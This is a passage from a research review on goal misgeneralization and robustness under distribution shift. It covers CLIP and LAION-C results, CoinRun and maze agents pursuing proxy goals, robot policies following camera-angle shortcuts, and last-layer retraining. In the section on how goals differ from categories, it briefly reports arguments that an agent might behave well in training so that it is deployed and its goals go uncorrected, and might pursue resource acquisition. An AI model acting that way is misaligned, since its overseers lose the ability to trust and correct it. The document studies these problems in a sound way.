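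Much the same group took on that job a year later. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) labelled 19,000 LAION pictures as natural, ambiguous or "renditions", meaning drawings, paintings and other pictures with flat or simplified textures. They then trained classifiers to sort the rest. By a strict count, at least 7.9% of the deduplicated LAION set were renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet. Renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the dataset left after the 2023 deletions, which had removed the near-copies for all the tests.

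They trained small CLIP models on 57 million images each and tested them on sets they had also cleaned of misplaced pictures. The figures are average accuracies in per cent.

| Training images | Natural test pictures | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Natural pictures, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random LAION sample | 37.0 | 39.6 |

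On most of the rendition tests, the model trained only on natural pictures reached about 0.4 times the accuracy of a model trained on an equally large random sample, though its accuracy on natural pictures did not suffer. That ratio hardly changed as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images, so more natural pictures did not make up for the missing renditions. All these models had the same small architecture, so the experiment can't show whether a larger model would have learned more from the natural pictures.

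The two papers' measurements are compatible, although the later paper describes its result as a direct challenge to the earlier one. CLIP can recognise a sketched dog after training on photographs of dogs and sketches of other things, but it does much worse after training on no drawings. The diversity that Fang and colleagues credited for CLIP's robustness is therefore, in the case of drawings, largely the presence of other drawings in the training data. Something else explains its robustness to unusual photographs, since the model trained only on natural pictures had the same effective robustness on those as models trained on all of LAION.

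These results still give the optimists some support. An accuracy of 17.8% is far above guessing on tests with hundreds of classes, so photographs alone do teach a model something about drawings. Models that started with more photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them. Broad data may therefore need only a few examples of each kind of situation.

### Six artificial distortions

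Removing pictures from the training data takes a lot of compute, because each comparison requires training a model from scratch. Li and colleagues instead made test pictures that were unlikely to resemble anything on the web. They grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as bird, boat and chair, and picked 273 pictures for each broad class. They then applied six distortions at five intensities, which gave about 131,000 images.

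- Mosaic rebuilds the picture from tiles, each a piece of some other picture with a similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts strips of the picture sideways and pulls its colour channels apart.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short, bent strokes.
- Geometric shapes covers it with up to 1,000 overlapping squares, circles and stars.
- Stickers covers it with up to 1,200 small patches cut from other photographs.
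- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

The researchers checked in three ways that these pictures were more novel to web-trained models than ImageNet-C's. One check, a search of LAION for similar pictures, showed that ImageNet-C's effects were common there, but it is weaker evidence that the new effects are absent. Photographic mosaics and glitch art exist online, and the team based its glitch effect on a publicly available program.

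The LAION-C researchers also reasoned that a harder test is probably a more novel one. Models had levelled off at high scores on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C but did much worse on LAION-C. However, even a familiar distortion can make a picture hard to recognize if it hides enough of the image. Some of the difficulty was also deliberate, because the team chose distortions that models handled poorly in early trials and set the top intensity so that either people or a standard vision transformer could only guess.

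The remaining check measured the distance between image datasets, again using the features of a CLIP model. LAION-C was about 70 units from LAION, and ImageNet-C was about 40. This is the best of the three checks because it doesn't depend on how well any model scores. But it compares datasets as a whole, so a few thousand mosaics among 400 million images would barely change the result. Together the checks make a good case that LAION-C is more novel than ImageNet-C, but they don't establish that the training data contained nothing similar.

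### How models and people did

The team tested 58 vision models, along with the multimodal models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both now old. Nineteen people also took the test in a darkened laboratory, completing 11,400 trials in total. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and had two more seconds to click on one of 16 icons.

Among the models with published results, accuracy ranged from 77.3% to 90.1% on undistorted ImageNet and from 19.2% to 67.5% on LAION-C, where guessing would give about 6%. GPT-4o scored 54.1% on LAION-C and Gemini scored 50.2%. LAION-C is useful for telling models apart because ordinary ImageNet accuracy predicts its results so poorly.

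The table gives percentage accuracy for the best person, EVA-G (which had the highest average), and two other models. The last column shows the ViT-H model after training on the distortions.

| Distortion | Best person | EVA-G | BEiT v2 (large) | ViT-H | ViT-H, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 58.0 | 48.8 | 52.4 | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | 55.3 | 53.6 | 44.8 | 51.2 | 93.6 |
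| Glitched | 78.7 | 70.8 | 63.2 | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 63.4 | 97.2 | 70.2 | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes | 40.4 | 81.0 | 11.8 | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 35.7 | 53.4 | 43.8 | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Average | 55.2 | 67.5 | 47.7 | 57.3 | 87.7 |

EVA-G beat the best human average by 12 points, even though that average favors people by combining the top human score on each distortion. Only a few years earlier, people had easily outperformed every model on unfamiliar distortions. Li and colleagues call the reversal a paradigm shift.

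EVA-G's lead comes entirely from the checkerboard, the shapes and the stickers. It did worse than the best person on the other three distortions, though another EVA model roughly matched the best person on the glitched pictures and did slightly better on the vertical lines. The researchers suggest that models do well on covered pictures because some of them, including the EVA family, are trained to fill in hidden parts of images. If so, those models had already trained on something like the shapes and stickers, even though these distortions were new to the dataset.

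That explanation can't be complete, because BEiT v2 also trains by filling in hidden parts. It beat the best person on stickers and did little better than guessing on geometric shapes, while ViT-H showed the opposite pattern. To a person, both distortions hide most of the picture. Which one is novel for a given model depends on the features that model has learned, and no one could have predicted it by inspecting the training images.

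The fine-tuning experiment tested whether the distortions had destroyed the information needed for recognition. The team took ViT-H, a large model first trained as a CLIP model on LAION's 2 billion image-text pairs, and fine-tuned it on more than 336,000 distorted pictures from ImageNet's training set. Its average score rose by 30 points, so most of its earlier errors were failures to use information that was still in the picture. A distortion stops being novel once it is in the training data, and a large model then largely masters it, as the optimists would predict, but this doesn't help with distortions that nobody thought to include.

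Zimmerli and colleagues compared 36 vision models on pictures altered by masks, pasted objects, colour changes, ImageNet-C corruptions and artistic styles. They measured how often an alteration made a model misclassify a picture it had originally classified correctly. After they adjusted for larger models tending to have more training data, a tenfold increase in model size was associated with a 12.5-percentage-point drop in this failure rate, and a tenfold increase in data size with a drop of only 0.5 points. The most robust model, the largest DINOv2, was trained on 142 million curated images, far fewer than many of its rivals. These are correlations, since the models differ in many other ways, but they are consistent with the rendition experiment, in which more data also did little by itself.

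### Whether models succeed in the way people do

A model can match people's accuracy while making quite different mistakes. Error consistency measures how far two observers are right and wrong on the same pictures, beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. If two observers each get 60% right, chance alone gives $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$. If they actually agree on 70% of the pictures, $\kappa$ is $0.18/0.48$, or about 0.38.

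On LAION-C, no model's consistency with people rose above about 0.45, which is similar to how older models did on older tests. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models have become more accurate without becoming more human, and that they probably use background pixels that people ignore. At the highest intensity, the stickers hide about 92% of the object, yet some models still name it correctly, possibly by using the scenery that remains. If so, some of the best evidence for robust perception reflects a shortcut, which works because the objects in these pictures still appear in their usual surroundings.

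The low consistency is weaker evidence of alien strategies than it looks. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the pictures from an older test before giving them to a CLIP model. Its consistency with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, which halved the remaining gap between models' consistency with people and people's consistency with one another. People do not agree perfectly among themselves, so 1 was never a realistic target. Some of the difference on that test came from fine detail that models use and people miss when they see a picture for only a fifth of a second. The same may not hold for LAION-C, where people had longer to look.

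Models don't outperform people on every such test, either. Zimmerli and colleagues showed six people photographs under a semi-transparent mask, with ten possible answers and no time limit. The people stayed above 93% accuracy at every mask strength and beat all five models tested. Those models were fairly small, and the mask left the object faintly visible, which may suit human vision better than LAION-C's clutter does.

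Even with these qualifications, LAION-C is the strongest evidence the optimists have from vision. Its distortions are far enough from ordinary web pictures that near-copies in the training data can't plausibly explain a score of 67.5%, and the result contradicts the pessimistic prediction that perception would collapse under any unfamiliar change. But every change in it is a covariate shift, which alters the picture and leaves the right answer the same, as when stickers cover part of a bird. The 16 possible answers are also all familiar. LAION-C doesn't test what happens when the right answer depends on something new, or when a system gains options it never had in training, and those shifts matter most to the argument about goals.

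### Average accuracy and the weakest cases

Averages can also hide failures. ViT-H averages 45.2% on mosaics, but it scores 89.0% at the lowest intensity and only 14.7% at the highest. BEiT v2 has a respectable overall score but fails almost completely on geometric shapes. When a system is in use, its performance on the worst cases may matter more than its average.

Current models show the same thing on much easier material. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find simple, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and each family was developed from a question that at least one of five recent models had got wrong at least once in four attempts.

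The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on every variant and every one of four attempts, those five averaged 85.8%. The drop is smaller than it would be if errors struck at random. With 16 answers per family, each right 97% of the time, a model would get through only

$$0.97^{16} \approx 0.61$$

of the families. The errors must therefore cluster in certain families, and the models answer most of the others with near-perfect consistency. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all the models, and extra reasoning time helped far less there than on text and symbols.

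These results don't measure how common such lapses are in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for questions that models fail. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of visual questions that need no specialist knowledge, also screened its items to keep them hard for the models it tested. The mistakes may not come from shortcuts either, and close variants of a question are hardly a distribution shift. But a model that can miscount mugs after getting a nearly identical picture right can fail without a novel situation, and a high average score in a novel situation doesn't guarantee that the model will recognise the particular thing it has to act on.

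## Agents whose goal depends on a visual cue

Both arguments assume that systems learn goals much as they learn visual categories. Agents that see only pixels allow a direct test of this assumption because they must work out what to pursue from the image. If the assumption is right, the predictivity and availability of cues should influence which goal an agent learns from ambiguous training, as they influence which cue a classifier uses.

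### CoinRun

The best-known test, now several years old, uses CoinRun, a platform game from Procgen. Procgen is a set of arcade-style games in which a program generates every level. The agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which earns the only reward, 10, and ends the level. Langosco and colleagues changed the game so that the coin always lay at the far right, beside the end wall, and trained a convolutional network on 100,000 such levels.

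The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the enemies, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. Ten training runs with different random seeds gave the same result. An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident, so the researchers measured how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their agents missed the visible coin less often than the invisible one, so seeing the coin may have had some influence. That influence can't have been large, because when Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, their agent earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or not.

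The 100,000 levels varied in almost everything except the coin's position, and that variety did not prevent the failure. But when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often, and higher percentages helped more. In Shah and colleagues' version, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough to produce agents that collected coins anywhere.

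"Reach the end of the level" could mean moving right or going to the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested which one the agent had learned by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so its goal was closer to moving right. The network also had a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward and guides training. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no significant difference to it. The output that chose actions had therefore learned a direction as its substitute for the coin, while the critic had learned a place with a distinctive look. So the cues that compete to become a goal need not be visual categories, even in an agent that receives only images.

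### Proxies that sometimes fail in training

In the basic CoinRun experiment, the proxy never failed during training, but agents can keep using a proxy that sometimes does. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, then widened the area in which the cheese could appear. The agent kept using location as a proxy until the area was quite large. In CoinRun, randomizing the coin's position in 2% of levels may have been enough to reduce reliance on the proxy because those coins could be anywhere, whereas going to the corner still mostly works when the cheese is near it.

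In another game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce. When keys outnumbered chests two to one, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that showed what it was carrying.

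Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in a grid world where agents collect apples, avoid monsters and can pick up shields that each protect against one monster. In 25-step training episodes, monsters were almost always present, so shields were nearly always worth collecting. In 200-step episodes, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters early, but those trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Their training rewarded apples and never shields, so it contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included times without monsters, behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

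*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why training may not correct a proxy goal that rarely fails. Suppose the coin is away from the end wall in 1% of levels, and an agent that runs to the wall always misses it there. The agent still averages 9.9 out of 10, so changing its goal would add at most 0.1 to the average reward, which is what ordinary training maximises. Regret is the gap between the best possible reward in a situation and the reward the agent gets. It is 10 in those levels, however rare they are, so they still matter in training that minimises the largest expected regret. The paper proves that an idealised version of this training is robust to goal misgeneralization. Existing versions were more robust than ordinary training but still sometimes failed.

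### Colour, shape and chance

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of the 102 trials in which the red line didn't block the way to the gem, which looks like a preference for colour over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that this description was too simple. The game shrinks each picture before the agent receives it, which makes lines disappear about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler version without this problem, which cut training from 40 hours of computing to 40 minutes, and trained more than 1,000 agents on it.

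A hundred of these agents, which differed only in random seed, learned to reach a yellow line. Most preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem, a difference due to the random seed alone. Most agents in both groups still moved competently.

The likely explanation is that images are stored as separate grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either. A green line is bright only in the green grid. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that agents relying on the green grid chose the green line, while those relying on the red grid chose the gem. In mazes with plain black backgrounds, agents split about evenly between a red line and a green one, though many had no strong preference. Their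 preference between these two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so something else must also have mattered.

To look for rarer differences, the researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Other oddities also appeared in a single agent, so the paper describes outliers on a scale of 1 in 500. The researchers searched many measurements for anything unusual, so this figure is not the rate of any particular fault. Each test used 1,000 mazes, which makes the strong preference for the gem unlikely to be measurement noise. Testing one trained agent may therefore reveal little about what the same training would produce on another run.

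### The preferences of 108 maze agents

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how a whole sequence of training affects an agent's goals. They trained convolutional networks with 4.8 million parameters to reach an object in small, randomly generated mazes. The object was black, red or blue, and was a cross, plus, diamond or ring. They trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations, then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, which was one of the eight red or black objects. This produced 96 more agents, for a total of 108.

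The researchers tested the agents in mazes that each contained two of 24 objects, whose features included one colour and two shapes that had never appeared in training. They ran 100 mazes for each of the 276 possible pairs and recorded which object the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

Training on one goal at a time did not require the agents to have consistent preferences between other objects. An agent could have taken crosses over rings, rings over diamonds and diamonds over crosses. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using a version of the Elo system that ranks chess players. The difference between two scores gives the probability that the agent picks one object over the other:

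$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the object pairs predicted which object an agent would choose more often in the remaining quarter, with an average accuracy of 89.7% excluding near-ties. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly coherent, even for unfamiliar objects. The average includes 190 agents that had trained with a second, worthless object in some of their mazes.

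Shape usually influenced those preferences more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. But which feature mattered more depended on the training object. An agent trained on a red cross mainly pursued crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mainly pursued red things.

This seems to contradict the yellow gem result, but different cues were easy to extract in the two games. Lines often vanished from Langosco and colleagues' shrunken pictures, whereas Brown and Young drew each object large enough for its shape to survive. Ease of extraction mattered in a similar way for Hermann and colleagues' image classifiers. The two game experiments also used different networks and training settings, so ease of extraction may not be the whole explanation.

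Early goals persisted through later training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still pursued blue things and diamonds much more than an agent trained only on a red cross. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new goal's other feature. For example, an agent trained first on a red diamond could learn to reach a red cross largely by pursuing red, and it ended up with a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross.

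### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young developed latent policy gradients, a method that predicts an agent's preferences from the list of goals it trained on. The method replaces the network with a much smaller model and simulates that model's training.

1. Describe the agent by ten numbers, $w$, one for each colour and shape. The value of an object is $v = \phi \cdot S w$. Here $\phi$ marks the object's colour and shape with ones and everything else with zeros. $S$ is a table, the same for all agents, that sets how quickly each feature gains value and how training on one feature affects the others.
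2. Convert the value into a probability of reaching the object when it is alone in the maze, $e^v/(1+e^v)$.
3. Simulate training by adjusting $w$ in small steps that make the agent more likely to reach its goal. A further term, with weight $\tau$, rewards some randomness, so the goal's value stops rising at $v = 1/\tau$.
4. If there is a second goal, repeat the simulation with that goal, starting from the $w$ that the first one produced.
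5. Predict choices in a maze with two objects by giving them weights $e^{v_a}$ and $e^{v_b}$, with a weight of 1 for reaching neither.
6. Compare the predictions with the real agents' choices, and adjust $S$, $\tau$ and the starting value of $w$ to improve the match.

The last step fits 57 numbers shared by all 298 agents. The fitted $\tau$ is about 0.70, so a goal's value levels off at about 1.43. The table below applies the fitted numbers to three training histories, assuming for simplicity that $w$ starts at zero and each stage runs until the value levels off.

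| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.80 | 0.63 | −0.20 |
| Red cross | 0.47 | −0.05 | 0.97 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

After training on the red diamond, a red cross already has a value of 0.60, the sum of its red and cross values. The second stage only has to add the remaining 0.83, and some of that goes to red. The cross value therefore ends up at 0.36 instead of 0.97. The second stage doesn't penalise diamonds directly, so their value hardly changes.

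The predictions also worked for training histories left out of the fitting. Their average error was 0.153, where zero is perfect and giving all three outcomes equal probability scores 0.368. A version that used only the most recent goal had an error of 0.207, so earlier training matters. The order of training matters less, since a version that treated both goals as if trained together had an error of 0.155. When Brown and Young fitted the method only to agents with one goal, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two goals much better than equal probabilities did.

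Each agent came from a single training run, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that another seed could have changed some individual preferences. The general patterns are more reliable because they average over many agents. However, all the agents had the same small architecture, and a larger or different network might learn other features more easily.

The method also shows how closely goals and categories are linked in these agents. If $w$ starts at zero, the value of a new object depends only on its similarity to the training goal, as measured by $S$. An agent trained in mazes with only one object did not need to separate recognising the object from pursuing it, so its goal may simply be a visual category that it moves towards. This supports the assumption that systems learn goals and categories in the same way, but only for agents too simple to recognise one thing and pursue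 another.

### Robots that follow the camera angle

A vision-language-action model for controlling robots starts from a model trained on images and text, then learns from demonstrations to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The instruction states the goal, so a visual shortcut can make the robot perform a different task from the one it was given.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, using the model $\pi_0$ and a real robot arm. In 20 demonstrations, filmed by the left camera, the arm put a tissue bag on a plate. In another 20, filmed by the right camera, it put a snack bag there. Both bags were always on the table. The researchers then swapped the cameras, so that each instruction came with the other task's viewpoint. People scored each trial 1 if the robot clearly did the task that went with the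 camera, 0.5 if its behaviour was unclear and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction.

| Training data | Average shortcut score | Correct task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object filmed by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| With artificial views from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object had its own instruction, and its demonstrations showed only that the camera did not determine the task. They never included either bag under the swapped camera, yet they were enough for the robot to handle the bags correctly. The original failure was therefore probably not due to a lack of skill, though the evidence is limited, with only ten trials per condition.

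The same problem occurs with much larger datasets. Xing and colleagues tested three models trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently went to pick up a can of Coke, a task found only in a different part of the collection. The collection combines many smaller datasets, each with its own scenes and tasks, so a model can often infer the task from the scene alone.

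Xing and colleagues measured how closely viewpoint and task are linked in a mixture of two equally large datasets that share neither. They assumed that the two are unrelated within each dataset. The link, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then

$$\bar{I} = \frac{4}{C + 4}$$

where $C$ adds up the variety of tasks and viewpoints within the two datasets, in bits. With one task and one viewpoint in each, $C = 0$ and the viewpoint completely determines the task. With four equally common tasks and four viewpoints in each, $C = 8$ and the link falls to a third. The viewpoint still identifies the dataset, but it no longer says which of the four tasks to do.

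More varied training data can also make shortcut reliance worse. In a simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint. The MiniVLA model then failed every time they paired a task with a different viewpoint. Varied data helps only if the shortcut cue varies independently of the task. Similarly, training on 100,000 CoinRun levels didn't help while the coin stayed at the end of the level.

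### Whether model size makes a difference

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) repeated the simulated camera test with more models. The table gives results for the largest difference between viewpoints. A shortcut means the robot attempted the task associated with the viewpoint instead of the task in the instruction.

| Model | Success, usual viewpoint (%) | Success, swapped viewpoint (%) | Shortcut, swapped viewpoint (%) |
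|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 62 | 10 | 0 |
| MiniVLA | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| $\pi_0$ | 70 | 0 | 99 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 66 | 0 | 100 |

The table is only weak evidence that larger models are more prone to shortcuts. SmolVLA, which is much smaller than $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$, did not do the wrong task after the swap, but it still failed 90% of the time, which looks more like capability misgeneralization than a better goal. MiniVLA has fewer than a billion parameters and took the shortcut every time. SmolVLA also took shortcuts when the cue was strong enough. On a real robot, it never did so when only the colour of a cup was correlated with the task, but it did in 27.5% of trials when a blue towel in the background was too.

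Gerigk and colleagues conclude that the size of the underlying vision-language model does not predict robustness. What that model learned in pretraining and how the later layers use the instruction seem to matter more. In the models they examined, the image pushed the early layers towards the task associated with the viewpoint. SmolVLA's later layers used the instruction to correct this, while in models prone to shortcuts the correction was weak or even in the wrong direction.

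They also developed a training method called task scrubbing, which trains a small classifier to identify the task from the model's visual features while changing those features to make the task harder to identify. This makes the link between the features and the task unstable, so the model relies more on the instruction. For $\pi_0$, shortcuts under the swapped viewpoint fell from 99% to 0% and success rose from 0% to 48%. A new classifier could still identify the task from the visual features afterwards, so the model had kept the information but no longer used it to choose actions.

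Goal misgeneralization also occurs in much larger models. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of arithmetic in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns. When they gave it 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. The model had asked a question before answering in every example, so the examples fitted the goal of always asking first as well as the intended goal. They tested only one model size and so did not study the effect of scale, though they noted that larger models, more data and more compute often improve robustness in general.

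There is good evidence that when several cues could serve as the goal in these systems, ease of extraction and the right kind of variety in training influence which one the agent learns to pursue. There is little evidence about scale, because most of the agents were small networks and the robot models differed in design and earlier training as well as size. Measuring the effect of size would require training agents that differ only in size on the same ambiguous task, with many random seeds for each.

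## Recognising the intended goal and acting on it

A classifier's only action is to label images, so recognising a polar bear correctly is all the task requires. An agent can recognise what its trainers intended and then do something else. The comparison with vision treats recognising the intended goal and acting on it as the same ability.

A thought experiment separates recognising the intended goal from acting on it. Suppose a harbour office trains an agent to send a tugboat to whichever vessel has called for help. Instead of camera images, the agent receives a complete and correct list of nearby vessels, with each one's type and whether it has called. By chance, whenever a call came in during training, the caller was the only fishing boat on the list. "Go to the vessel that called" and "go to the fishing boat" therefore earned the same reward every time.

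Suppose also that the agent gives each vessel a score and sends the tug to the highest:

$$v = w_c\,c + w_f\,f$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the vessel has called and $f$ is 1 if it is a fishing boat; otherwise each is 0. In training, $c$ and $f$ were equal for every vessel, so only the sum $w_c + w_f$ mattered. An agent could earn full reward with $w_c = 0.9$ and $w_f = 0.1$, or with $w_c = 0.1$ and $w_f = 0.9$. If a ferry then calls while a fishing boat is working safely nearby, the ferry scores $w_c$ and the fishing boat scores $w_f$. An agent with $w_f = 0.9$ sends the tug to the fishing boat, even though its list correctly shows that the ferry called.

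A few calls from ferries during training would help this agent. Better perception would not, because the agent made no perceptual error. A larger network would not necessarily help, because nothing in the training data favours one pair of weights over the other.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that ambiguous training can produce such an agent. It also cites a result by Richens and Everitt that an agent which stays capable across many changes in its environment must have learned how that environment works. Nothing comparable forces the agent to learn the intended goal. If the tug had a false belief about tides, it would sometimes run aground and lose reward, but its preference for fishing boats loses no reward until a different vessel calls. This supports the pessimistic argument's missing premise, that competence can survive a shift better than the goal does, but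 only for goals that training has failed to tell apart.

### How goals differ from visual categories

When a classifier misperceives an image, such as by calling a cow a camel, anyone who checks the picture can usually see the mistake. A wrong goal can go unnoticed for as long as it leads to the rewarded behaviour. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues that some wrong goals may be rewarded consistently. For instance, many real tasks require an agent to acquire resources, so training on a wide range of them could keep reinforcing resource acquisition as a goal in itself. The paper also describes an agent that understands it is in training and behaves well because high reward makes people more likely to deploy it and less likely to change its goals. Nothing in an image classifier's training similarly rewards it for hiding its reliance on snow.

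This difference supports the pessimists' view. It also means that a fall in visible errors is better evidence of progress in vision than it would be for goals.

Testing before release supports the optimists' case because, as Hadshar (2023) points out in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, a wrong goal often makes a system bad at its job. Her example is a classifier that learned to treat a ruler in a photograph as a sign that a tumour was malignant. It would do badly on more varied pictures, so its makers would be unlikely to release it. Agents whose wrong goals make them fail in testing are also unlikely to be released. The tugboat agent, however, would pass any test in which only fishing boats called for help. Testing therefore removes the most obvious wrong goals but leaves those that testers did not think to look for.

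In a 2023 review, Hadshar found the evidence for goal misgeneralization weak. Every example she found was a demonstration, some with crude differences between training and testing, and none had caused harm in the real world. She says this may be because the problem does not affect AI systems to a harmful degree, or because it appears only in systems more goal-directed than those of the time. She also notes that the demonstrations show only behaviour, which is not enough to establish what goal a system has learned, or whether it has one.

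People can also tell a language model the goal, which they cannot do with a classifier, and this favours the optimists. The harbour office could write "go to the vessel that called, whatever its type", which would distinguish two goals that the rewards did not. A model may also apply an instruction more widely than its training required. According to *The Alignment Problem*, InstructGPT learned to follow instructions mainly in English but also followed them in French. But an instruction helps only if it influences what the model does, and the robots followed the camera angle even though they had been given the right instruction.

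### Networks that hold the right feature but underuse it

Even image classifiers can represent the right feature without relying on it. The early layers of a network turn a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer scores each label by multiplying these numbers by weights and adding up the results. An error can come from poor features or, as with the tugboat agent, from poor weights.

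Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested which was responsible using versions of Waterbirds. They trained ResNet-50 networks on pictures whose backgrounds matched the type of bird 50%, 95% or 100% of the time, then tested each network on ordinary pictures and on pictures of the same birds against plain grey.

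| Background matches bird in training | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary pictures (%) | Worst-group accuracy, grey background (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

The network trained without any examples of birds in the wrong setting did worse than chance on its worst group, yet it recognised the birds almost perfectly when the background was removed. It had the features it needed but gave more weight to the background. These networks were first trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so they may have learned those features there rather than from Waterbirds.

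Kirichenko and colleagues then kept the features fixed and trained a new last layer on a small set of pictures in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on standard Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA hair colour. It also rose from 55.6% to 70.1% on a text task, identifying toxic online comments. Average accuracy fell by about four points on both image tests, because the shortcut had been useful on most pictures.

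This is encouraging on the question Kirk and Krueger considered most important, which is whether brief fine-tuning can correct what a model learned in pretraining. If a model already represents the intended goal, trainers may only need to change how much the model relies on it.

However, the networks did not always represent the intended cue well. In another test, each picture had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and a harder image, the intended cue, in its bottom half. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, networks ignored the bottom half and scored 0% on the worst group. Kirichenko and colleagues could still classify the bottom half from the networks' features with high accuracy if it was another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck. Training in which a simple shortcut always works and the intended cue is complex is also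 the case most like a proxy goal that never fails in training.

Retraining also depends on having the right data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why the method seemed to work even when the new data had the same shortcut as the old. They found that it gave no improvement over ordinary training when the balance between groups was truly the same. Methods that appeared to need no information about the groups were balancing them indirectly, for example by giving more weight to pictures the original network got wrong. To correct a goal this way, trainers would have to find or anticipate cases in which the intended goal and the proxy lead to different behaviour.

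Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied last-layer retraining to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can improve worst-group accuracy but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations. Kirichenko and colleagues' own results on shape bias show a similar limit. Retraining the last layer on repainted pictures raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them gave 81.4%.

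### Answering questions about a blank picture

*To See or To Please* looks for a similar gap between representation and behaviour in models that answer questions about pictures. It put 1,000 questions to each of nine models, once with the real picture and once with a black rectangle in its place. The analysis then asked three things in order:

1. Did the black picture make statements such as "the image is completely black" more probable?
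2. Did it substantially change the probabilities of the words in the model's answer?
3. Did the model still give a definite answer, or did it decline or point out that the picture was blank?

An answer counts as a language shortcut if the model passed the first check but not the second, and as visual sycophancy if it passed both and still made something up. The second term is misleading, since nobody pressed the model to agree with anything and the test does not show that it was trying to please. The paper suggests the alternative "visual akrasia", which means acting against one's own better evidence.

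The table gives the share of questions in each category for three pairs of models. In the remaining questions, at most 0.4%, the black picture did not register.

| Model | Language shortcut (%) | Visual sycophancy (%) | Refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 27.5 | 25.5 | 46.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion | 4.7 | 40.1 | 55.2 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 11 billion | 21.2 | 34.3 | 44.5 |
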